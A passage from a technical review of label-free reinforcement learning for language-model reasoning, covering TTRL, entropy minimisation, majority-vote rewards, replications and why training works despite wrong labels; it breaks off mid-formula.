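Zuo and colleagues suspected that TTRL fails when a model knows too little about the problems it trains on. They divided MATH-500 by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five levels. The last column gives the average response length in tokens.

| Level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | 2,339 → 624 |
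| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% | 2,125 → 614 |
| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 2,121 → 672 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% | 1,775 → 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | 1,751 → 985 |

The gain shrinks from about 45 points at level 1 to 17 at level 5, as the hypothesis predicts. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) found that the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gained less at level 5 (23 points) than at level 4 (32 points).

Before training, however, the model did oddly worse on level 1 problems, the easiest, than on levels 2, 3 and 4. Its level 1 responses were also its longest, averaging close to the 3,072-token limit. After training, they were about a quarter as long. The untrained model could probably already do much of the level 1 mathematics but lost marks because its responses ran too long, so a good part of the 45-point gain may come from learning to finish sooner.

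The model also seems to do better on hard problems when trained on easier ones at the same time. The final scores of the five separate runs had a simple average of about 64%, while the same model reached 73.0% when trained on all 500 problems together.

### Temperature, batch size and number of passes

Like other reinforcement learning methods, TTRL needs suitable settings. Zuo and colleagues report two failed attempts on AIME, one with an unsuitable temperature and one with an unsuitable batch size (the number of examples in each update). In both, the entropy of the model's outputs stayed high, so its responses never became consistent.

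A higher temperature makes the model's training responses more varied and more likely to include a correct one, which matters most on hard problems, but it also spreads the votes across more answers. Zuo and colleagues used 1.0 for the Qwen2.5-Math and reasoning models and 0.6 for the rest. They trained for 80 episodes on AIME, 30 on AMC and 10 on MATH-500, because small, hard test sets needed more passes. The choice of algorithm mattered less. On MATH-500, training followed nearly the same course with GRPO, PPO and PRIME, which scores individual steps of the reasoning.

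Someone using TTRL on real questions would have no answer key for comparing settings. They could still track three measures that Zuo and colleagues recorded during training: the entropy, the average reward and the share of responses that agree with the majority. These measures would have revealed the two failed runs. They are less helpful if the model is settling on wrong answers, because entropy then falls and agreement rises just as in a successful run.

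### Cost

If one episode is one pass through the problems, the AIME run required 153,600 responses (30 problems × 64 responses × 80 episodes), or 5,120 per problem. An ordinary majority vote over 64 responses needs one-eightieth as many and no training. The total could reach about 470 million tokens at the limit of 3,072 tokens per response, and the limit for the reasoning models was more than ten times higher. TTRL also used half of the responses to update the model's weights. Zuo and colleagues ran all their experiments on eight Nvidia A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

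A frozen model could use the same compute for a much larger vote, but its accuracy would soon stop improving. By the formula above, extra votes only bring the result closer to the answer the model already gives most often. Training can change which answer that is, which is the main argument for spending the compute on training instead.

TTRL needs less compute with a smaller model or fewer responses per vote. In *MS-TTRL* (2026), training Qwen3-1.7B with TTRL on three reasoning tasks outside ordinary mathematics took 141, 38 and 28 minutes. In *SelectTTRL*, Li, Yue and Gao (2026) used 32 responses for the vote and 16 for training, on four processors. They also trained on only 35% of the questions, chosen in advance by a signal inside the model. Compared with training on all the questions, this lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 87.2% to 86.6% on MATH-500 and from 23.5% to 19.8% on AIME 2025.

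### Replications in 2026

Zuo and colleagues' 2025 results come from small open models. Several groups have since rerun TTRL as a baseline for their own methods. Mehrish and Vascon ran the broadest check, with seven models, six test sets and three runs of each combination. The average gain was 20.4 points, but half of the test sets were MATH-500 or parts of it, so the average depends heavily on one benchmark.

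In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) kept the original 64 votes and 32 training responses. Wang, Wang and colleagues used 32 votes and eight training responses, and scored each model after a fixed amount of training. In *TTPO*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied TTRL to newer models in thinking mode and to more recent contests. The table shows a selection of the results, including the less favorable ones.

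| Source | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrish and Vascon | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 41.1% |
| Mehrish and Vascon | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 23.5% | 21.2% |
| Mehrish and Vascon | DeepSeek-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2025 | 6.4% | 15.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 36.7% |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2025 | 6.1% | 17.4% |
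| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| Wang, Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | AIME 2026 | 65.8% | 66.4% |

Mehrish and Vascon reproduced TTRL's best-known result. Their final score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 is within a point of the one Zuo and colleagues reported and, like Zuo and colleagues, they found a small loss on GPQA. The starting scores differ much more, at 6.7% for Mehrish and Vascon and 12.9% for Zuo and colleagues. A model's score before TTRL evidently depends a good deal on how it is prompted and sampled, so the final scores are more trustworthy than the gains.

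Final scores can also differ between studies. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct started between 40% and 44% on MATH-500 in three studies, then reached 61.6% in the original experiments, 57.4% in those by Wang, Wang and colleagues, and 52.1% in those by Lin and colleagues.

Failures are easier to see when researchers score the model at the end of training rather than at its best point along the way. Wang, Wang and colleagues tried 30 combinations of model and benchmark. TTRL raised the score in 23, left it lower than before TTRL in four, and caused the model to collapse in three. All seven failures involved models with three billion parameters or fewer. In the worst case short of collapse, a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on multiple-choice mathematics questions.

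Qwen3-4B gained 33 points on AIME 2024 in one experiment but less than one point on AIME 2026 in the other. It started at 3.3% in the first and 65.8% in the second, and the choice of exam can't explain a gap that wide. That gap must come mostly from how the two groups ran the model, for example whether it could reason at length before answering. Even after TTRL, the model in the first experiment scored far below what Qwen3-4B achieved in thinking mode without any extra training.

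Across AIME 2026 and two other recent contests, TTRL raised the average score from 38.0% to 40.2% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 57.4% to 58.8% for Qwen3-4B, and from 60.7% to 63.0% for Qwen3-8B. Wang, Lu and colleagues report the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) from each run, so these figures may overstate the gains. On the other hand, they trained only low-rank adapters, which may have reduced the gains. Still, the original experiment gained 27 points, which suggests that TTRL helps most when a model is performing well below its ability, and much less when it has already been trained to reason.

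## How does entropy minimisation work, and how is it related to majority voting?

TTRL needs a final answer that can be automatically extracted from each response and compared with the others. This works for a boxed number but usually not for code, because two correct programs are rarely identical. Entropy minimisation uses the model's own probabilities, as Tent does for image classifiers, so it doesn't need to compare answers. It scores a response by how concentrated those probabilities were at each token.

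### Five certainty rewards

A certainty reward combines the token probabilities along a response into one number. Let pₜ(v) be the probability of token v at position t, yₜ the token the model chose, Hₜ the entropy at that position, and T the number of tokens in the response. U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. He et al. list five rewards of this type, and some researchers use the first without dividing by T.

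| Reward | Formula | What scores highly |
|---|---|---|
| Negative token entropy | −Σ Hₜ or −(1/T) Σ Hₜ | Text with few open choices along the way |
| Sequence log-probability | Σ log pₜ(yₜ) | Text made of probable tokens |
| Raw probability | The product of all pₜ(yₜ) | The same text, by a much wider margin |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U‖pₜ) | Text during which the model all but ruled out most of the vocabulary |
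| Top-two gap | Average of (largest pₜ − second-largest pₜ) over the tokens of the final answer | A final answer whose tokens had no close rivals |

Token entropy equals negative log-probability on average, but not for each response. If the model splits its probability 90–10 between two tokens, the entropy is 0.47 bits whichever one it picks. The log-probability is −0.15 bits if it picks the likely token and −3.32 if it picks the other, so the average is −0.47.

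Dividing total entropy by length can reverse the ranking of two responses. A 200-token response with 0.5 bits of entropy per token has a total of 100 bits, and a 400-token response with 0.3 bits per token has a total of 120. Since lower entropy scores better, the shorter response ranks first by total entropy and the longer one ranks first by average entropy per token.

Raw probability is the exponential of the log-probability, so it ranks responses in the same order but exaggerates the differences. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 50 tokens has a probability of about 0.5% and one of 100 tokens about 0.003%, which is nearly 200 times less, while the log-probability only doubles in size. Training on raw probability therefore strongly favours short responses.

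Self-certainty resembles negative entropy, but it averages over the whole vocabulary with equal weight, so it depends mostly on how improbable the unlikely tokens are. Suppose a vocabulary of four tokens has probabilities of 91%, 3%, 3% and 3% in one distribution, and 50%, 49%, 0.5% and 0.5% in another. The first has lower entropy (0.58 bits against 1.08) and a much larger gap between its top two probabilities. But the second has higher self-certainty (2.33 bits against 1.83), because two of its tokens have probabilities closer to zero. A model can therefore have high self-certainty even when it gives two continuations nearly equal probability.

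### Lowering entropy with and without training

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, tested three ways of lowering entropy.

- EM-FT is direct fine-tuning. The model writes one response to each prompt, and the program adjusts the weights to lower the total token entropy along that text.
- EM-RL is reinforcement learning. The model writes four responses to each prompt, and the reward is either the negative sum of token entropies or the sequence log-probability.
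- EM-INF leaves the weights alone and adjusts the next-token probabilities while the model writes.

The first two have the same aim but reinforce different things. EM-FT makes the model more decided at each position of a given text. It gives an early choice no credit for the certainty that follows from it. EM-RL does give that credit. If a particular opening step leads to text in which the model is seldom in doubt, the whole response becomes more probable, including the opening step. The gradient of the expected total entropy has two terms,

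E[Σ ∇Hₜ] + E[(Σ Hₜ) ∇log π(y)],

where π(y) is the probability of the whole response. EM-FT uses the first term, and EM-RL with the token-entropy reward uses the second.

Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics prompts and Eurus-2-7B-SFT, a model already fine-tuned on worked solutions, on 25,000 coding prompts. The prompts were separate from the test questions. The table compares the results with those of models trained on the true answers using GRPO or RLOO, a closely related algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others. The mathematics average covers MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and two other sets. All figures are percentages.

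| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Mathematics average | LeetCode | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 15.6 | 24.9 | 26.1 | 18.4 |
| RLOO, true answers | 73.0 | 23.3 | 43.9 | 28.3 | 26.7 |
| GRPO, true answers | 71.8 | 21.1 | 42.1 | 25.0 | 25.8 |
| EM-FT | 67.2 | 14.4 | 40.2 | 28.3 | 17.2 |
| EM-RL, log-probability | 67.2 | 21.1 | 41.6 | 31.1 | 21.7 |
| EM-RL, token entropy | 70.8 | 18.9 | 42.9 | 29.5 | 24.5 |

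On the mathematics average, training with token entropy as the reward worked about as well as training with the true answers. EM-FT came within four points of RLOO with about one-thirteenth of the computation, although it didn't help on AIME or LiveCodeBench. Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop the reinforcement-learning runs early. If they measured accuracy on that set, the decision depended on labels, even though the reward didn't.

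The results were much weaker with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. RLOO raised its MATH-500 score from 40.6% to 52.0%, but the three entropy methods reached only 41.0% to 42.2%, and all three lowered its score on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that Llama's confidence is a less reliable sign of correctness in mathematics. They also tested the methods on predicting a person's attitudes from that person's earlier statements, a task where certainty about what people in general think is of little use. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed at about 66% with every method.

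EM-INF works on the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. Before the model picks each token, the program takes 5 to 15 gradient steps on the logits to lower their entropy, stopping once the entropy falls to a set threshold. The most probable token stays the most probable, so greedy decoding would give the same text. The method only changes which other tokens the model might sample. It needs one response per question, whereas a majority vote needs several.

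EM-INF raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on the five mathematics tests from 40.5% to 42.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's from 19.6% to 21.7%. A simpler technique, which lowers the sampling temperature at each token until the entropy reaches a target, gave averages of 43.3% and 23.1%, so the added complexity of EM-INF doesn't seem to be needed on mathematics.

Its best-known result comes from SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 4.6% of the main problems unaided and 10.7% with EM-INF. GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model from 2024, solved 9.2%. Each main problem is worth about 1.5 points, so the lead over GPT-4o is one problem. On the easier subproblems, GPT-4o led by 35.4% to 27.1%.

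Certainty can also guide a frozen model one reasoning step at a time. In *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen and Llama models write two, four or eight candidates for each step and keep the one with the highest self-certainty. On MATH-500, this beat greedy decoding and in several cases equalled or beat a majority vote with a similar token budget. Most of the benefit came from the first few steps. Correct solutions had higher self-certainty than incorrect ones from the start, which suggests the choice of approach matters more than certainty in the later algebra.

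### Test questions, training questions and a single question

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents RENT, the closest counterpart to TTRL. RENT uses average negative token entropy as the reward and trains the model on the test questions for every benchmark except GSM8K. The other trained methods in this section use separate training questions, so they adapt the model without labels but are not test-time training methods.

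In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced Intuitor, which uses self-certainty as the reward in GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, which is also the source of MATH-500, with seven responses per problem. They chose self-certainty partly because earlier work had found it less biased towards long responses than entropy is.

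Intuitor raised the three-billion-parameter model's score from 67.3% to 79.2% on GSM8K and from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH-500. GRPO with the true answers reached 82.6% and 63.6%, so the claim that Intuitor "matches" it is slightly overstated. On LiveCodeBench, however, Intuitor raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, although the model had trained only on mathematics, while the model trained with GRPO scored 8.5%.

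The model with 1.5 billion parameters improved far more, from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. Better mathematical ability can hardly explain all of that gain. Before training, this model tended to produce repetitive gibberish, and it first learned to write coherent solutions.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, reduced the training data to one question. Their loss is the average token entropy over the response,

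L = (1/T) Σ Hₜ,

and the program lowers it directly, as in EM-FT. Training takes ten steps, with 64 responses in each. One question that met their selection rule describes the pressure of wind on a sail, which varies with the area of the sail and the cube of the wind's velocity, and asks for the velocity that gives a certain pressure.

After ten steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score over four mathematics benchmarks, a logic test and a coding test rose from 29.2% to 51.1%, and its MATH-500 score from 53.0% to 78.8%. Another seven-billion-parameter model also averaged 51.1% after more than 600 steps of reinforcement learning on 129,000 labelled problems.

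The model can't have learned much mathematics from a single question about sails. Gao and colleagues describe the method as shaping the model's distribution rather than learning, and several of their results fit that description. Accuracy peaked at around step ten and then fell, even though entropy kept falling throughout. Training on many questions instead of one gave a lower average, 43.0%. The trained model also did best at low sampling temperatures.

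The headline score needs qualification, though. Gao and colleagues needed labels to choose the question, because they looked for one that the model answered correctly only some of the time. The label for the sail problem was slightly off, at 12.8 miles per hour when the arithmetic gives about 12.7. Training was also erratic, and changing only the random seed could change the average mathematics score by a factor of two. The published figures are peak scores, and Gao and colleagues chose the training temperature partly because its greater variance allowed higher peaks, so a typical run would do worse.

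Other models gained less or got worse. The average over six tests rose from 37.3% to 42.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 32.0% to 33.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. It fell from 50.3% to 49.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 49.3% to 44.5% for a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on true answers. The order of training seems to matter, since reinforcement learning after entropy minimisation brought further improvement.

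*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, the 2026 version of the work, also finds substantial gains in a seven-billion-parameter model pre-trained from scratch on text without the benchmark questions. It adds this model to rule out the possibility that Qwen's large gains came from having seen the questions in pre-training.

### Rewarding the frequency of an answer

Entropy minimisation can also apply to what responses mean, and this brings it close to voting. In Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), the method of Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, the model writes a group of G responses and a program sorts them into clusters with the same meaning. The semantic entropy of the group is

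H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), with p(c) = (responses in cluster c) / G.

The entropy is zero if all the responses mean the same thing, even if their wording differs. The reward for a response is p(c), the share of responses in its cluster. GRPO then turns these rewards into advantages as usual.

In the earlier example of eight rollouts, the majority reward penalised the correct answer, 17, because it had two votes and 42 had three. Under EMPO the rewards are 3/8 for 42, 2/8 for 17 and 1/8 for each of the three answers that appeared once. The mean is 2/8, so the responses ending in 17 have an advantage of zero. The update still moves the model towards 42, but it doesn't directly push it away from 17.

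For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues compared final answers using simple text-matching rules. For questions with free-form answers, they used a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters to check whether two answers implied each other. EMPO then depends on a model other than the one being trained, though not to check whether answers are correct. It skips questions with very high semantic entropy, because the leading cluster is unreliable, and those with very low semantic entropy, because more training would mainly add overconfidence.

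Zhang and colleagues trained on 20,000 mathematics questions, which did not include the test questions. On five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score rose from 30.7% to 48.1%, slightly above the 46.8% it reached when trained with GRPO and the true answers. In the conference version of the paper, the average rose from 33.7% to 51.6%.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 18,000 questions from physics, economics, social science and other fields. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, rose from 32.1% to 50.1%, compared with 54.5% for GRPO with reference answers. But the untrained model scored 46.8% with five worked examples in its prompt, so most of the improvement was available without training.

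### One distribution under three rewards

A small example shows exactly how the methods are related. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, and that each answer is a whole response, so differences in wording don't matter. The majority reward is 1 for A and 0 for the others. The frequency reward, as in EMPO, is the answer's probability, and the log-probability reward is the natural logarithm of that probability. In each cell below, the first number is the reward minus the mean reward, and the second is that difference divided by the standard deviation, as in GRPO.

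| Answer | Probability | Majority | Frequency | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +0.50 → +1.00 | +0.12 → +0.96 | +0.34 → +0.92 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.50 → −1.00 | −0.08 → −0.64 | −0.17 → −0.48 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.50 → −1.00 | −0.18 → −1.44 | −0.58 → −1.59 |

All three rewards favour A, but a small training step increases a different quantity under each. The majority reward increases the probability of the leading answer. The frequency reward increases the chance that two independent responses agree, which is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The log-probability reward increases the mean log-probability, −1.03, which is the negative of the entropy, so the step lowers entropy.

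The three rewards also raise A's probability at different speeds. Suppose training adjusts one score per answer, and a softmax converts these scores into probabilities. A small step of size η then raises the probability of A by about 0.095η under the majority reward, 0.062η under the log-probability reward and 0.022η under the frequency reward. GRPO's scaling removes most of this difference, as the second numbers for A show. The majority reward still penalises B and C equally, while the other two penalise the runner-up, B, less and the rarest answer, C, more.

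Softer rewards may help if the correct answer is a close second, because it keeps more of its probability while training on other questions improves the model. But if the correct answer is rare, they suppress it even faster than majority voting does. In either case, repeated updates tend to concentrate the probability on one answer. For majority voting, He and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that this is the answer that was most probable at the start.

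He and colleagues fit nearly all these rewards into one formula, the cross-entropy between a reference distribution q and the model's distribution p:

−Σ q(v) log p(v).

For self-certainty, q is uniform, and the reward grows as the model's distribution moves away from it. For log-probability, q puts all its weight on the token the model chose, and the reward grows as the model's distribution moves towards it. For token entropy, q is the model's own distribution. Voting and EMPO use the same formula but apply it to whole answers instead of tokens.

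### Where the equivalence ends

The worked example treated each answer as one response, but a model can reach the same answer through many different texts. A vote adds these texts together, whereas a token-level reward such as log-probability scores each one separately. Suppose answer A has 60% of the probability, spread over 60 solutions with 1% each, and answer B has 40%, spread over four solutions with 10% each. The majority reward gives A an advantage of +0.4 and B −0.6, while the log-probability reward gives A −0.92 and B +1.38. The first reward trains the model towards A and the second towards B, because B gets fewer votes but each of its solutions is more probable.

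Most tokens in a solution are connecting words, repeated symbols and layout rather than mathematics or the final answer. A model can lower its token entropy by becoming more certain of its reasoning, but also by using stock phrases. Shorter responses also have a higher total log-probability, and repetitive ones can have a lower average entropy. Changes in phrasing, length or repetition don't affect a majority vote if the final answer stays the same.

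Neither approach was clearly better for mathematics in two experiments that compared them using the same training questions. Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding each response according to how often its final answer appeared among the responses to the same question. With this reward, the model averaged 40.7% over the five mathematics tests, compared with 42.9% for token entropy, but it did better on MATH-500, with 73.2% against 70.8%. They used only four responses per question, so the vote was crude. Zhao and colleagues used seven, and with Qwen2.5-3B voting beat self-certainty on both mathematics tests, by 82.0% to 79.2% on GSM8K and by 63.6% to 61.2% on MATH-500.

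The two models that Zhao and colleagues trained differed more in how they wrote. Training on self-certainty made responses much longer, while training by voting hardly changed their length. On LiveCodeBench, the model trained by voting scored 8.6%, slightly below its starting score, and the one trained on self-certainty scored 15.3%. A reward that covers the whole text can evidently change a model's writing in ways that a vote on final answers does not, in this case for the better.

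Token-level rewards can also be used where majority voting is impossible. Prabhudesai and colleagues argue this for free-form answers, and Agarwal and colleagues could not report a voting result for code because their program couldn't extract answers to compare. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 3,200 programming problems with self-certainty as the only reward, without running any of the code it wrote. The model scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, the same score as after training on mathematics. The subject of the training questions apparently made little difference, so the model may have learned how to set out a solution rather than how to program.

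## Why can a model learn from labels that are often wrong?

When Zuo and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the majority vote gave the right label for 37% of the problems, yet training tripled the model's accuracy. Researchers have proposed three explanations. One is that most individual rewards are correct even when the label is wrong. Another is that training mostly strengthens answers the model already tends to give, which are often right. A third is that wrong labels on different problems push the model in unrelated directions, so their effects largely cancel out.

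### Lucky hits

A wrong label can still produce correct rewards because the reward program only compares answers. A response with a different wrong answer gets a reward of 0, just as it would with the answer key. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". In their AIME run, label accuracy rarely passed 50% during training, but reward accuracy started at 92% and stayed above 75%.

The effect depends on how scattered the wrong answers are. Let m be the share of responses that give the winning answer and c the share that give the correct one. If the winning answer is wrong, the program wrongly rewards a share m and wrongly rejects a share c, so for that problem

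reward accuracy = 1 − m − c.

The untrained model's most frequent answer accounted for only 16.6% of its responses. If none of the responses to the mislabelled problems were correct, reward accuracy would be about 83% on those problems and 90% overall, close to the measured 92%. A weaker model can therefore have more accurate rewards, because it makes more mistakes for the program to reject. *TR-ICRL* (2026) found the same pattern with a method that puts reward messages in the model's prompt and does not change its weights. On AIME 2024, its labels were 16.56% accurate and its rewards were 71.71% accurate.

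### Accurate rewards and bad updates

Rewards can be accurate without being useful. The untrained model got about 13% of its AIME responses right, so a program that gave every response a reward of 0 would be about 87% accurate and would teach the model nothing.

Reward accuracy counts every rollout equally, whereas GRPO gives more weight to each of the few rollouts that earn a reward. This weakness is clearest on problems with no correct response. Suppose all 32 rollouts for a problem are wrong and the most frequent answer appears five times. Gold labels would give every rollout a reward of 0, so the problem would have no effect on the weights. The vote gives those five rollouts a reward of 1. Its reward accuracy is still 27/32, or 84%, but GRPO gives each of the five an advantage of +2.32 and each of the other 27 an advantage of −0.43. The update strengthens one wrong answer at the expense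 of all other answers, including any correct answer that the 32 rollouts missed.

Such problems are common. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, examined a batch of 256 training problems with 16 responses each. On 92 of the problems, all 16 responses received the same gold reward, so the gold reward gave no training signal, but the vote often still gave one.

Lucky hits also become rarer when the wrong answers agree. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of 32 responses in which 18 share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and four give other wrong answers. Only the last four get the right reward, and each correct response gets an advantage of −1.13. In their audit of a TTRL run on MATH-500, reward accuracy was 94.7% at the start and 94.2% at the end, when 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong responses. Some imbalance towards this kind of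 error is inevitable, because a wrong answer can only win the vote if it gets at least as many votes as the correct one.

In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of scatter by training the same model on the same AMC problems in two formats, one with free-form answers and one with four options. With free-form answers, reward accuracy was well above label accuracy, and the model improved steadily. With four options, the gap between the two measures almost vanished, and the model's accuracy rose at first but then collapsed. Mistakes that would have produced many different numbers were now limited to three wrong options.

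A better measure than reward accuracy is Youden's index, which *Rate or Fate?* (2026) applies to GRPO:

J = 1 − (share of wrong responses that earn a reward) − (share of correct responses that earn none).

On average, the advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore moves the model towards correct answers if J is positive and away from them if J is negative. When a problem's label is wrong, no correct response earns a reward, so J can't be above zero. In the example with 18 matching wrong answers, J is −0.82. It is closer to zero when the wrong answers are more scattered.

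Lucky hits can explain why a wrong label does little damage on the problem it labels, but not why the model improves. The improvement has to come from correctly labelled problems or from training on one problem improving the answers to another.

### Sharpening

A model can still improve a lot on a problem whose label is correct. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and no other answer more than 10% of the time, the vote among its answers will usually be right, and training can raise the 30% towards 100%.

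Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, developed this idea into a general account, which they call sharpening. Training a model on its own outputs can't create information that the model doesn't already have. But the model may have knowledge that ordinary sampling seldom brings out. They define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards the responses with the highest self-reward, a score computed from the original model alone:

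trained model's response to x ≈ the y that maximises r_self(y | x).

In the simplest version, the self-reward is the log-probability of the whole response. This is easy to compute for a given response, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method can always do it efficiently. Training does part of this search in advance, so the model doesn't have to repeat it for every question.

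Sharpening helps only if the responses with the highest self-reward also tend to be the best ones. To check this without training, Huang, Block and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one. This often beat greedy decoding.

He and colleagues worked out what sharpening does under majority voting. Their starting point is the usual training objective, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current policy. The policy that maximises it is

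π_new(y) = π_old(y) · exp[r(y)/β] / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward r is 1 for responses with the majority answer and 0 for all others. An idealised step therefore multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales. If that answer had a total probability of p, its new probability is

p_new = p·e^(1/β) / [p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p].

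Each step multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1, this factor is about 2.72, so an answer that starts at 50% rises to 73%, 88% and 95% in three steps. One that starts at 16.6% rises to 35%, 60% and 80%. The majority answer gains probability whether or not it is right. In the example from Shen and colleagues, where the majority answer is wrong, the probability of the correct answer would fall from 31% to 16%, 7% and 3%.

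He et al. prove that repeated steps bring the probability of the initial majority answer ever closer to 100%. The steps don't change the relative probabilities of the solutions that lead to that answer, so the model can still reach it in different ways.

The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes, that each real update covers at least some fixed fraction of the idealised step, and that training on one problem doesn't affect the others. The worked numbers show the direction of training but not its speed. Fan and colleagues, for instance, set β to 0.001, so the full idealised step would multiply the odds by e^1000. A real update covers only a tiny part of that distance.

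He and colleagues checked the assumptions by training on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. On one of them, the majority answer's share rose from 12.7% at the first step to 39.4% at the tenth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. The majority answer stayed the same on all four problems. Labels are less stable when a model trains on many problems at once. Lin and colleagues track how often each problem's label has recently changed, and distinguish problems on which answers have competed for the lead from those that one answer has always dominated.

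### Where sharpening falls short

Sharpening a model's initial answers to each problem separately can't change which answer wins the majority vote, so it can't raise accuracy above that of the first vote. Sharpening alone could nearly explain the AIME result, which beat the first vote by only about one problem. It doesn't explain MATH-500, where TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 64 responses from 66.4% to 85.2%.

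He et al. looked for such changes by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base in 25 separate runs, each on one randomly chosen MATH-500 problem. The reward was the average log-probability of the tokens, a measure of certainty, rather than a vote. The correctness of the model's greedy answer changed in only three runs, from wrong to right in two and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, training only made the model more confident in its existing answer. Training on a single problem therefore seems to rarely correct a mistake on it.

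Training that mostly reinforces wrong answers can still correct a model's mistakes on other problems. The same researchers chose six problems on which the response with the highest reward was usually wrong, and trained the model on each one separately. They then tested it on two other problems that it had previously got wrong, and it had learned to solve both. These two may have been unusually easy to correct, because they were the same two that had gone from wrong to right in the earlier runs.

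A harder test used 32 training problems on which the initial majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. At most two labels were right at any early step, and none were right after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. Lucky hits can't explain this, because many of the wrong answers matched the wrong labels, and sharpening the model's answers to these problems could only reinforce the wrong ones. The model must have learned something from these problems that didn't depend on correct labels.

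### Errors that cancel across a batch

A training step adds up the gradients from all the problems in a batch and updates one set of weights, which the model uses for every problem. Wilson and colleagues argue that the effect of wrong labels must therefore be judged across the whole batch. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a problem's own gradient changed the model's output on that problem less than twice as much as a step along another problem's gradient. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

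A wrong label therefore has little influence even on its own problem. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the problems where the gold reward gave a signal. The update based on votes still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these problems, by a first-order estimate.

To measure the effect of the errors, Wilson and colleagues computed two updates from the same responses, one with majority rewards and one with gold rewards. They split the first into two parts:

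G_vote = (1 − s) G_gold + E,

where E is at right angles to G_gold. The number s is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that is missing from the vote's update. The misdirection, R, is the length of E divided by the length of G_gold. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate. Only misdirection changes where the update points, and the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

(1 − s) / √[(1 − s)² + R²].

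For the first batch, the shrinkage s was −0.055 and R was 0.43, which gives a cosine of 0.93 and an angle of about 22 degrees. The negative shrinkage means the vote moved the model a little further in the gold direction than the gold rewards did.

Misdirection tends to be small in large batches because the part that gradients have in common adds up faster than the parts specific to each problem. The sum of B vectors of length 1 has a length of about √B if their directions are unrelated, but its length grows in proportion to B if they share a direction. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the common part is only about 0.16 of the length of a typical gold gradient, and the part specific to each problem is about 0.99. Over 256 problems, though, the common parts add up to about 42 times that length and the specific parts to only about 16 times. The common part becomes the larger of the two at a batch size of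 about 37.

Now suppose that 76 labels are wrong and that each causes an error of length 1. If the errors have no common direction, they add up to about 9. If they all point the same way, they add up to 76. When the errors are unrelated, misdirection shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, even if most of the labels are wrong. Otherwise it levels off at

R ≈ ε (ℓₑ/ℓ_g) √(ρₑ/ρ_g),

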